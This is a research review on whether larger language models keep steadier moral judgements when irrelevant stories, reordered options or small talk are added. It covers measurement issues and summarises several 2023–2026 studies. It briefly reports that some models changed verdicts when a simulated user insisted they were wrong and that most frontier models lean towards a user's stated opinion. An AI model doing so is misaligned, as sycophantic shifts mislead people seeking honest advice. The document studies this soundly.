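# Do larger and more capable language models make steadier ethical judgements under distraction?

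## What counts as distraction, robustness and scale?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and hold conversations. Many people now ask them for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague or who was at fault in a quarrel. Researchers have found that a model's verdict on a moral case sometimes changes when someone adds or rearranges morally irrelevant material. Findings differ on whether this happens less with larger and more capable models, partly because studies use different definitions of a distraction, a stable judgement and a larger model.

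The idea of testing whether distractions affect moral judgement comes from psychology. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people were more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. "Situationists" in philosophy and psychology take such results as evidence that character explains less of our behaviour than we suppose. Their critics question the experiments, or accept that character traits may themselves depend on the situation.

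### One case in four versions

Take an invented case, about a woman called Dana and a borrowed bicycle.

| Version | What the model reads | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean case | Dana borrows a colleague's bicycle at lunch, scrapes the paint on a wall and puts the bicycle back. The colleague has not noticed. Should Dana (A) tell the colleague or (B) say nothing? | – |
| Irrelevant story | On her way to work Dana walked past a bin that smelled of rotten fish. Later, she borrows a colleague's bicycle… | No |
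| Reversed options | …Should Dana (A) say nothing or (B) tell the colleague? | No |
| New fact | …The colleague had told Dana that the bicycle was going for scrap that evening and that scratches did not matter… | Quite possibly |

The clean case is the moral case as first written. The rotten fish is a distraction, meaning material added to a moral case that gives no reason to judge it differently. Reversing the options changes only the framing, which is how the case and the question are presented. So does rewording the case or retelling it from another point of view. The remark about scrap is relevant context because it removes most of the harm that Dana's silence would do, so a model would be right to change its advice.

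Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, require a model both to ignore chat about the weather and to revise its advice when the facts change. They note that a person should normally keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not after hearing on the way that a child has had a medical emergency. A model that held to the promise anyway would be too rigid.

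Few people would dispute that the rotten fish is morally irrelevant, but other distractors are harder to judge. Suppose Dana had learned that morning that her father had died. His death has nothing to do with the bicycle, yet many people would blame her less for keeping quiet, and some would say she had no duty to raise the matter that day. Shaw and colleagues faced this problem when choosing stories for their experiments. They define a moral distractor as emotionally charged context that adds no morally relevant facts. They took short first-person narratives from a psychological database and removed the emotionally extreme ones by hand, because a death in the family, for example, could plausibly excuse a person from the usual duties. They also put the word "Later" between each story and the case to separate them in time. They still call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual"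 and do not guarantee it for every purpose.

What counts as a distraction depends partly on the question, because a fact can matter to one question and not to another. Grief may reduce the blame Dana deserves without weakening her duty to own up. So a story may be a fair distraction in a study of what a person should do but not in a study of who is at fault.

Researchers also classify emotional detail differently. Tennant and colleagues list the emotional tone of a conversation among the things that should make no difference. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, add phrases such as "terrified screams" to moral dilemmas and treat them as morally relevant, citing research in which such details change human judgement. The two positions are closer than they look, since the screams come from the people whom the action would help, whereas the smell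 of fish has no connection with anyone's interests. But people may respond to details they should ignore, and Sauter and Schirmer leave open how far this kind of sensitivity is desirable.

Some changes in framing are also borderline cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited disputes and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. Still, the authors concede that retelling a first-person story in the third person can change how responsible someone seems or how prominent their intentions are, and that these changes can matter morally. One of their supposedly superficial edits removes the narrator's height and weight from a discussion of body image, details that some readers might consider morally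 relevant.

Some experiments go further and give the model bad arguments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* They had another model invent cultural, historical or legal background. In one example, it added that a refugee whose children the authorities take away "is a criminal for stealing". The researchers reasonably hold that this does not make it acceptable to leave the children without care. A model that changes its verdict here is responding to something offered as a reason, so this failure differs from one caused by a bad smell.

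### Robustness

Robustness is the tendency of a judgement to stay the same when only morally irrelevant things change. Liu and colleagues define this formally by comparing *y*, the model's verdict on the clean case, with *y*<sub>P</sub>, its verdict after a perturbation P. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input or the conversation that does not change the moral situation. The model fails whenever *y*<sub>P</sub> ≠ *y*.

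The definition covers only whether a model's answers stay the same, so a model can be robust and wrong. A model that replied "say nothing" to every version of Dana's case would be perfectly robust, even though most people would think that answer wrong in the clean case. Tennant and colleagues deliberately score consistency rather than correctness, because reasonable people disagree about the dilemmas they use. They compare this to arithmetic. If a system answers 4 to 3 + 1 and 5 to 1 + 3, we can tell that something is wrong with it without seeing its working. But consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, since a system that answered 5 both times would pass the test.

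A model's judgements can also stay steady because it fails to detect the distraction. When Liu and colleagues drew symbols such as green ticks and red crosses on their images, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6, an early open model, changed its verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. The same model changed its verdict in over 95% of cases when a simulated user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the apparent visual robustness of the early LLaVA models to weak image processing. When weak models are compared with strong ones, robustness may therefore seem to fall with capability merely because the stronger model can read the distraction.

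### Flips and shifts

Studies mostly use two measures. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a distraction or other perturbation. The shift in probability is the change in how strongly the model leans towards one option. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly. Otherwise they ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

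Counting flipped verdicts and measuring shifts in probability can give different results. Suppose a model gives "tell the colleague" a probability of 0.95 on the clean case and 0.60 after the story about fish. The probability has fallen by 35 percentage points, but the verdict has not flipped. On another case the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, so the verdict flips after a shift of only two points. If a distraction raises the probability by 20 points in half of the cases and lowers it by 20 in the rest, the average shift is zero, however many verdicts have flipped.

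Sauter and Schirmer therefore report the average shift, the rate of flips across the 0.5 mark and the share of cases close to that mark. Most average shifts in their 22 models were between 5 and 15 points. A shift of 10 points can flip only cases that start within 10 points of the 0.5 mark. They also found that newer releases from most developers choose the rule-keeping action more firmly on clean cases, so a newer model may flip less often than an older one even if a distraction moves its probabilities just as far.

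The order of the options affects both measures. A model that gave a probability of 0.9 to whichever option was labelled A would appear firmly in favour of telling when telling came first and firmly against it when it came second. Shaw and colleagues, who track the probability of the action that keeps a moral rule, average it over both orders. This model would then score 0.5, which fairly reflects that it has no preference for either action.

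### The noise floor

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Suppose a model picks "tell the colleague" with probability *p* and "say nothing" otherwise. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since each of the two ways to disagree has probability *p*(1 − *p*). Even without any distraction, the runs disagree 18% of the time when *p* = 0.9, about 2% when *p* = 0.99, and 50% when *p* = 0.5.

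This rate of disagreement on unchanged cases is the noise floor, and a flip rate means little without it. If the story about fish lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, one clean run and one distracted run will disagree 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). Reporting that 26% as the effect of the story would overstate it badly, since two clean runs would already disagree 18% of the time.

One remedy is to remove the randomness. "Temperature" controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Liu and colleagues ran all their tests this way. But Tennant and colleagues point out that models hosted on companies' own servers can vary in their answers even at temperature 0. They also fixed the random seed, though cost limited them to one seed per model. Removing randomness also doesn't help with a case at 0.51, where almost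 any added sentence might change the verdict, whatever it was about. Such cases need a comparison with neutral text. Shaw and colleagues use dull stories, about getting ready for work for instance, alongside their pleasant and unpleasant ones, so that they can separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of extra text.

The other remedy is to repeat the clean case. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per scenario by combining three wordings of the question with two orders of the options and running each combination ten times. With *p* near 0.9, an estimate from 60 independent answers is typically off by about four percentage points, which is tolerable when averaging over a hundred or more scenarios.

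van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each clean dispute three times on four models and took as their noise floor the share of disputes in which the three verdicts were not all the same. It ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 8.3%. Superficial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and the authors conclude that these flips fall largely within the noise.

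That conclusion is a little too favourable to the models. Three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a model chooses between two options and picks its usual one 90% of the time, three runs fail to agree 27% of the time. The flip rate compares a single run on the edited dispute with the most common verdict of the three clean runs, and chance alone would produce a mismatch only about 12% of the time. The forum allows five verdicts, which changes these figures but not their order. The average also hides a difference between models. GPT-4.1, the most self-consistent of the four, flipped on 7.3% of superficial edits, nearly twice its own noise floor, while DeepSeek V3 flipped on 8.2%, well below its floor. The small edits probably do have some effect, which is easiest to see in the model with the least noise.

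### Four meanings of "bigger" and "better"

People who say that one model is bigger or better than another may have any of four things in mind.

People who call a model larger may mean that it has more parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The Qwen3-VL models in the study by Liu and colleagues range from 2 to 30 billion parameters. They form a family, which means that one developer released them in different sizes under the same name and generation.

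A "larger" model may be one trained with more computation. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, measure size this way because training computation predicts a model's performance better than its parameter count does. Training computation increases with more parameters or more training text. Some of their tests used snapshots of a model with a fixed parameter count, taken at points from 33.6 million to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training, a roughly 12,000-fold increase. They warn against using computation to compare different model families, because developers balance parameters and text differently.

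People who call a model "more capable" may mean only that it came out later. A new generation usually brings new data and training methods, and often new sizes, so Liu and colleagues treat the effects of size and of a newer release as separate questions.

Or they may mean that its developer trained it to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Many such models let the user turn this on or off. Sauter and Schirmer turned it off in the newer models they tested to keep the comparison with older ones fair.

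Scale covers the number of parameters and the amount of training computation. Capability is how well a model does on general tests, and it depends on training method and date as well as on scale. The distinction matters most for the leading commercial models, because their developers often keep model sizes secret. McKenzie and colleagues had no computation figure for GPT-4, so they marked its results at the edge of their graphs. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore provide evidence about capability, but not about scale. Even where sizes are public, a correlation across model families mixes size with everything else that differs between developers, and Sauter and Schirmer caution that their correlations do not isolate a cause. Comparisons within one family come closest to testing scale alone.

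Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse at first and then recovers. McKenzie and colleagues studied models up to GPT-4 and found tasks of both kinds, as well as one on which performance improved and then declined. In moral judgement, inverse scaling would appear as a flip rate that rises with model size. Two sizes are too few to establish a lasting trend, because a flip rate that rises from a small model to a medium one could still fall in larger models.

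## Do irrelevant emotional stories move larger models less?

Shaw and colleagues added stories like the one about rotten fish to more than 2,000 moral cases and tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on them. Three are small. Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B have about 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B has about 3 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the fourth, GPT-4.1, but it is almost certainly much larger. On clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the right action by about one percentage point and Llama's by about thirty. This gap suggests that larger models are steadier, though much of it depends on how it is measured.

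### The stories and the images

Shaw and colleagues used 30 short texts and 30 images as distractors, with ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative items in each set. The texts came from a database that includes readers' ratings of their pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores from 1 to 4 counted as negative, 4 to 6 as neutral and 6 to 9 as positive. The researchers removed stories that were emotionally extreme, taught a moral lesson or changed mood partway through, then rewrote the rest in the second person. MORPH-1K, a later test of frontier models, reuses these stories.

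One positive story describes a slow Saturday breakfast with a newspaper, and a neutral one describes brushing out a beehive hairdo after a party. In one of the negative stories, a drunk man at a railway station, stinking of sweat and alcohol, grabs your sleeve. This story involves being accosted by a stranger as well as a bad smell, so if the next case is about stopping to help a stranger, some readers might find your wariness excusable. The screening made the stories mild, but it could not rule out every such connection between a story and a case.

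The researchers took the images from another rated collection, leaving out people, animals and extreme subjects such as a nuclear explosion. A positive image might show beautiful scenery, a neutral one a wall, and a negative one garbage.

### MoralChoice and the rule-following probability

The most detailed results come from MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short cases that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues published in 2023 in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Each case offers two actions. Annotators labelled which rules each action breaks, using ten common moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break your promises".

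Half of the set consists of low-ambiguity cases, in which one action is clearly better. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidates. Scherrer and colleagues removed duplicates, had three annotators judge each remaining case, and kept 687, including a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The other 680 cases are dilemmas in which either action may break a rule, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. For these, the researchers wrote 100 examples by hand and had another OpenAI model produce more in the same style.

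Shaw and colleagues put a story in front of each case and then asked "Which of the following would you do?" The model could answer only A or B. From the probabilities of the two answers they calculated what is here called the rule-following probability:

rule-following probability = p(a<sub>f</sub>) / (p(a<sub>f</sub>) + p(a<sub>v</sub>))

Here a<sub>f</sub> is the action that follows a given rule and a<sub>v</sub> is the action that violates it. If a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a<sub>f</sub>, 0.20 to a<sub>v</sub> and the remaining 0.20 to other text, the rule-following probability is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Dividing by the combined probability of the two actions keeps a model from scoring badly just because it sometimes writes something other than A or B. The researchers calculate this for every rule on which the two actions differ and average the results.

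This measure depends on a single wording of the question. Shaw and colleagues varied only the order of the options. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over three wordings, each with both orders of the options, because earlier research had shown that models are sensitive to how a question is asked. Their own results suggested that this sensitivity makes some models uncertain even on easy cases.

### Results on the clear-cut cases

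The table gives the average rule-following probability on the low-ambiguity cases.

| Model | Clean case | Positive story | Neutral story | Negative story | Fall from clean to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55% | 98.07% | 97.91% | 95.81% | 1.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20% | 74.69% | 75.71% | 66.51% | 29.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98% | 99.05% | 98.79% | 86.09% | 11.9 points |
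| GPT-4.1 | 99.82% | 99.71% | 99.64% | 98.75% | 1.1 points |

Negative stories produced the lowest score in every model, but emotion explains only part of Llama's 29.7-point fall, the source of the paper's headline figure of "over 30%". Neutral stories about everyday chores lowered Llama's score by 20.5 points, and pleasant stories lowered it slightly more. Its scores also fell fairly evenly across the moral rules. Llama seems to have trouble with any long passage before a question, and unpleasant content adds about nine points to the drop. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, neutral stories did no harm and negative ones caused nearly all of the damage.

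With only ten negative stories, it is also hard to know how well the results would hold for others. The statistical tests account for differences between cases but not between stories, so their very small p-values do not resolve this uncertainty.

Images had weaker effects. Shaw and colleagues tested them on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, a version of Qwen that accepts images. Negative images lowered Gemma's score on clear-cut cases from 97.42% to 96.28% and Qwen's from 99.24% to 98.86%, though Qwen's drop was not statistically significant.

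### The ceiling effect

Irrelevant emotional stories made both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-4B about seven times as likely to choose the wrong action. GPT-4.1's probability of doing so rose from 0.18% to 1.25%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 2.02% to 13.91%. In percentage points, the increase was much smaller for GPT-4.1, at about 1 point compared with about 12.

Log-odds make such comparisons easier. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 when *p* is 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is about as large as the step from 90% to 99%. For the rule-following probability, *p*/(1 − *p*) simplifies to p(a<sub>f</sub>)/p(a<sub>v</sub>), the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds between two tokens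 is the difference between their scores.

For GPT-4.1 the clean log-odds is ln(0.9982/0.0018), or 6.32. After a negative story it is ln(0.9875/0.0125), or 4.37, a fall of 1.95. The same calculation for all four models gives these falls:

| Model | Fall from clean case, in points | Fall from clean case, in log-odds | Fall from neutral story, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
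| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 2.06 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 | 1.95 | 1.25 |

GPT-4.1 is the steadiest of the four models in percentage points, but in log-odds it moved from the clean case about as much as Qwen3-4B and much more than Gemma-3-4B. The two measures differ because of a ceiling effect, in which even a large underlying change near the top of a scale produces only a small change in the score. GPT-4.1 may be especially close to the ceiling because its predecessor, GPT-4, wrote the clear-cut cases, though no one has tested whether that matters.

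GPT-4.1 does very well when the effect is measured in percentage points, which is the better scale for estimating how often an unpleasant anecdote will spoil a model's advice on an easy case. Its advantage mostly disappears in log-odds, which is the better scale for judging whether a larger model is more able to ignore irrelevant material.

The log-odds in the table are only a rough guide, however, because they come from averages over hundreds of cases. If GPT-4.1 starts at 99.82% on each of 100 cases and a story lowers every case to 98.75%, each one falls by 1.95 in log-odds. If the story instead lowers two cases to about 46% and leaves the other 98 unchanged, the average probability is still 98.75%, but the average fall in log-odds is only about 0.13. Only case-by-case figures could show whether a story has a small effect on every case or a serious effect on a few.

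Harder cases should make shifts easier to detect, because a model that starts well below 100% has room to move in either direction. On the 680 dilemmas, GPT-4.1 started at 70.88% and fell by 0.9 points after negative stories. Gemma fell by 1.0, Qwen by 2.5 and Llama by 4.9. Small falls on the dilemmas are weak evidence of steadiness, however, because the scoring can hide shifts. If one action in a dilemma is a lie and the other breaks a promise, a model that drifts towards lying loses points under "Do not deceive" and gains exactly as many under "Do not break your promises". The two changes tend to cancel when the researchers average over the rules.

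### Judging other people

The other two test sets give a better check because no model starts close to 100% on most of the verdicts. In both, the model judges someone else's behaviour. Shaw and colleagues put the story in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, so that the unpleasant experience is presented as the model's own.

The researchers took 500 questions of the form "Is [some action] wrong?" from Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements about everyday situations, and had the models answer "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong". Negative stories raised the probability of "wrong" from 12% to 33% in Qwen3-4B, from 33% to 50% in Gemma-3-4B and from 78% to 83% in Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1 had the smallest increase, from 29% to 33%, in both percentage points and log-odds.

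GPT-4.1 also responded differently from the small models. Neutral stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" to 35%, more than negative stories did, so unpleasantness cannot explain the increase. Its probability of answering "good" fell from 34.9% on the clean cases to 30.6% after neutral stories and 28.6% after negative ones. Unpleasantness therefore seems to have made "good" slightly less likely, but the shift was towards "acceptable" rather than "wrong".

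The length of the stories may partly explain these changes. The stories average 941 characters, about sixteen times the average of 57 for the Norm Bank questions. In the third test set, the questions are longer than the stories. It consists of 250 posts, averaging 2,158 characters, from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. The models chose one of the forum's five verdicts for each post and gave a short explanation.

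GPT-4.1's judgements barely changed on these posts, and none of the differences from the clean posts was statistically significant. The largest was in the probability that only the other party was at fault, which fell from 87.3% to 84.5%.

Irrelevant stories made Qwen3-4B, one of the small models, much more lenient towards the narrator, whatever the story's mood. With negative stories, its probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 49% to 12%, while its probability of blaming both parties rose from 3% to 6%. Its overall probability of blaming the narrator fell from 52% to 19%. Neutral and pleasant stories also roughly halved the verdicts against the narrator alone. Shaw and colleagues emphasise that negative stories made the small models more likely to blame both parties, and they describe this as greater disapproval, but that description does not fit Qwen3-4B well.

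The models' explanations showed little sign of the stories' influence. The researchers used a program to detect appeals to values such as care, fairness and loyalty in the explanations. The mix of values was nearly the same with and without the stories, even where the verdicts had changed.

GPT-4.1 was steadier than the small models in two tests where a ceiling effect cannot explain the result. This suggests that more capable models are steadier, but the evidence comes from a single model, which differs from the other three in developer, training data and training method as well as size.

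### Three families in different sizes

To isolate the effect of size, Shaw and colleagues repeated the test on clear-cut cases with smaller models from the same families. The last two columns below are calculated from the averages in their paper's appendix.

| Model | Clean case | Neutral story | Negative story | Fall from clean, in points | Fall from clean, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
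| Gemma-3-270M | 48.62% | 49.43% | 49.68% | −1.1 (a rise) | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 91.05% | 91.05% | 77.39% | 13.7 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55% | 97.91% | 95.81% | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.89% | 65.90% | 61.89% | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20% | 75.71% | 66.51% | 29.7 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.80% | 71.32% | 66.77% | 14.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.68% | 90.44% | 87.47% | 8.2 | 1.15 |
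| Qwen3-4B | 97.98% | 98.79% | 86.09% | 11.9 | 2.06 |

The researchers conclude that some larger models are more sensitive but that there is no consistent trend, and the table supports this. As model size increases, sensitivity rises and then falls in Gemma, and it rises in Llama. In Qwen, the trend depends on the measure used, because the smallest model has the largest fall in percentage points but the smallest in log-odds.

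Some of the smallest models' apparent steadiness comes from their inability to do the task. Gemma-3-270M scores about 49% on clean cases, no better than chance, so it has no preference for the right action that an unpleasant story could weaken. Llama-3.2-1B, at 65%, has only a weak one. When sensitivity rises from these models to the next size up, it is because the larger model has a stronger preference for the story to weaken, which is not evidence of inverse scaling.

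The same point applies to Qwen, though less strongly. Its clean log-odds rise from 1.4 to 3.1 to 3.9 as the models grow, so the larger models have more log-odds to lose. The falls are 51%, 37% and 53% of those starting values, with no consistent trend as size increases.

None of these models has more than about 4 billion parameters, and no family has more than three sizes. The clearest improvement is from Gemma-3-1B to Gemma-3-4B, because both models can do the task and the fall is smaller on both scales for the larger one. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B can also both do the task, but there the larger model has the larger fall on both scales. These two comparisons point in opposite directions, so they cannot establish a rule, especially for models hundreds of times larger.

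### Training, instructions and reasoning

The researchers also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. Negative stories lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 10.0 points before tuning and 1.7 points after it. The fall grew from 5.1 to 29.7 points in Llama-3.2-3B and from 6.7 to 11.9 in Qwen3-4B. Measured in points, tuning seems to have made Gemma steadier and the other two less steady. However, the untuned models scored only 65% to 72% on clean cases, far from the ceiling, which makes falls in points harder to compare. In log-odds, the tuned version moved more in all three families, though only slightly more in Gemma (0.55 against 0.46).

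Telling the model to ignore morally irrelevant context increased the fall in Gemma's score from 1.7 to 2.8 points and in Llama's from 29.7 to 31.1, and Shaw and colleagues infer that the biases are "deeply embedded". This conclusion is too pessimistic for Qwen3-4B, where the same instruction cut the fall from 11.9 points to 1.8. It is also slightly too pessimistic for Gemma and Llama, because the instruction lowered their scores on clean cases as well, and their falls became slightly smaller when measured in log-odds. GPT-4.1's fall went from 1.1 points to 0.8. A warning in the prompt is easy to add and sometimes works very well, but a developer would have to test it on each model.

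Reasoning mode reduced the effect of negative stories when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. The researchers tried it only with Qwen3-4B, on 50 clear-cut cases. Without reasoning, negative stories lowered the score from 95.46% to 88.04%, a fall of 7.4 points, or 1.05 in log-odds. With reasoning, the score fell from 99.37% to 98.18%, a fall of 1.2 points, or 1.07 in log-odds.

Reasoning looks more helpful when negative stories are compared with neutral ones instead of with the clean case. It cut the difference between neutral and negative stories from 3.06 to 1.06 in log-odds. The two comparisons give different results because, without reasoning, Qwen did better after a neutral story (99.37%) than on the clean case. Fifty cases are too few to explain why, and other studies have tested reasoning mode on more models.

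After a story about a roommate who did not value cleanliness, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and that this might influence the decision. This suggests it was predicting what a person in that mood would do. The wording partly encourages such a prediction, because the question asks what "you" would do just after the story has described your morning. A model could believe that helping is right and still predict that someone in a bad mood will walk past. Until someone tests a version that asks what the person *should* do, we can't tell whether part of the effect on MoralChoice is a change in prediction rather than in moral judgement. This objection applies less to the Norm Bank results, because the models there had to say whether an action was wrong.

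### The experiments on people

Shaw and colleagues say their results mirror trends in human moral psychology, but the human findings are less secure than this suggests. Baron (1997), in *The Sweet Smell of... Helping*, reported that people in a shopping mall were more likely to pick up a stranger's dropped pen or give change for a dollar when they could smell baking cookies or roasting coffee. Baron also found some evidence that the smells worked by improving people's mood.

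A larger body of research concerns disgust, and it resembles the Norm Bank test more closely because participants judge how wrong other people's actions are. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 experiments that exposed people to something disgusting but unrelated to the case they were judging. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01.

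One of the most striking individual results also failed to replicate. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water and asked them to judge acts such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. Judgements were 1.09 standard deviations harsher after the bitter drink than after water. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined 11 repetitions of the experiment with 1,137 participants. The average wrongness rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, so a weak drink does not explain the result.

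Johnson, Wortman and colleagues also found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of moral judgements in two studies totalling 1,412 people. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water produced the harshest judgements in the first of their two studies, which suggests that any influence may come from discomfort in general. Psychologists have not settled the matter, and *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) reviews several ways to reconcile the conflicting findings. The disgust experiments do not refute Baron's result, because he measured helping rather than condemnation.

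It is doubtful that language models are copying a human weakness, because the rise from 12% to 33% in Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "wrong" looks much larger than anything in the careful human studies, although those studies measured ratings of wrongness instead. Shaw and colleagues suggest that models may learn the effect from stories that use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, untuned models should show the effect clearly, because they have learned only to continue text. Their shifts were smaller in log-odds than those of the tuned models, although their preferences on the clean cases were also much weaker.

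## Do frontier models ignore irrelevant details in moral cases?

The frontier models of early 2026, the most capable then available, barely change their moral advice when a user remarks on the weather, and they list much the same moral considerations whether or not an unpleasant story comes first. They are less steady when the user raises the same considerations in a different order, and most lean towards an opinion the user has stated. In research on slightly older models, some were worse than ordinary people at picking out the important features of a messy case.

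### Six models against lay people and philosophers

In *Discerning What Matters* (2026, first released in 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked people and six models to list the morally relevant features of a short case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, DeepSeek V3, and Llama 3.3 from Meta.

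The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. A panel of 590 people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. If two competitors have scores β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>2</sub>)</sup>). Lay people's answers have a score of 0, so if a model has a score of 0.33, its answers would beat theirs 58% of the time.

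For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. They removed morally loaded words that might reveal the answer and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional moral philosophers and recruited a new panel of 586 people. The table gives the scores for identifying the morally relevant features, with the implied chance of beating the lay answer in brackets.

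| Answers from | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
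| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

Four models beat the lay answers on the published cases, but none did on the new ones. Claude and Gemini did worse than lay people at weighing the features of the new cases, with scores of −0.34 and −0.17, but no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models seem to have trouble noticing what matters, though the philosophers did no better than lay people at that either.

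This reversal is hard to attribute to the irrelevant details because so much else changed between the experiments. The published cases, unlike the new ones, may have been in the models' training data. The new cases also had fewer moral cue words. Different lay people wrote the benchmark answers, and most of the judges lived in the United Kingdom rather than North America. A clean test would need each new case in two versions, with and without the irrelevant details.

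The lay benchmark was also higher than a typical lay answer, because the researchers kept the best of several people's answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the judges. GPT-4o, which held up fairly well, had helped to rewrite the new cases.

### Small talk about the weather

In a June 2026 study, Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compared models' responses to the same dilemma with and without a distraction. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 200 dilemmas. Half are everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap goods made in sweatshops for a charity event, and half are higher-stakes choices that an AI agent might face.

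In each conversation a simulated user describes the dilemma, gives one reason for an action and one against it, then asks "So what do I do?" The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or gave no opinion. They also added a relevant remark, an irrelevant remark or neither, and tested a second version of each remark in capital letters to suggest strong emotion. With 200 dilemmas, this makes 12,000 conversations per model (200 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), or 48,000 across the four models.

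The models gave free-form answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). A score of 0.25 meant roughly "do part of it" and 0.5 "do most of it". Two people checked 50 questions per model. Gemini's scores exactly matched theirs 86% of the time, while the two people matched each other 94% of the time.

The irrelevant remark was very mild. The researchers had Gemini write something "positive and generic", and in the example they print the user asks "have you noticed how gorgeous the weather is outside today?" Gemini 3.1 Pro chats briefly about the sunshine and then returns to the sweatshop goods. Average scores hardly moved:

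| Model | Average change after the irrelevant remark | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.021 | −0.040 to −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.027 | −0.040 to −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.007 | −0.009 to +0.023 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +0.003 | −0.007 to +0.013 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's change was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was little more than 1% of the two-point scale. A relevant remark, such as a new time limit or physical obstacle, moved the same model by about 0.68 points, or 25 times as far. Gemini's small response to the weather therefore wasn't due to a general insensitivity to added details.

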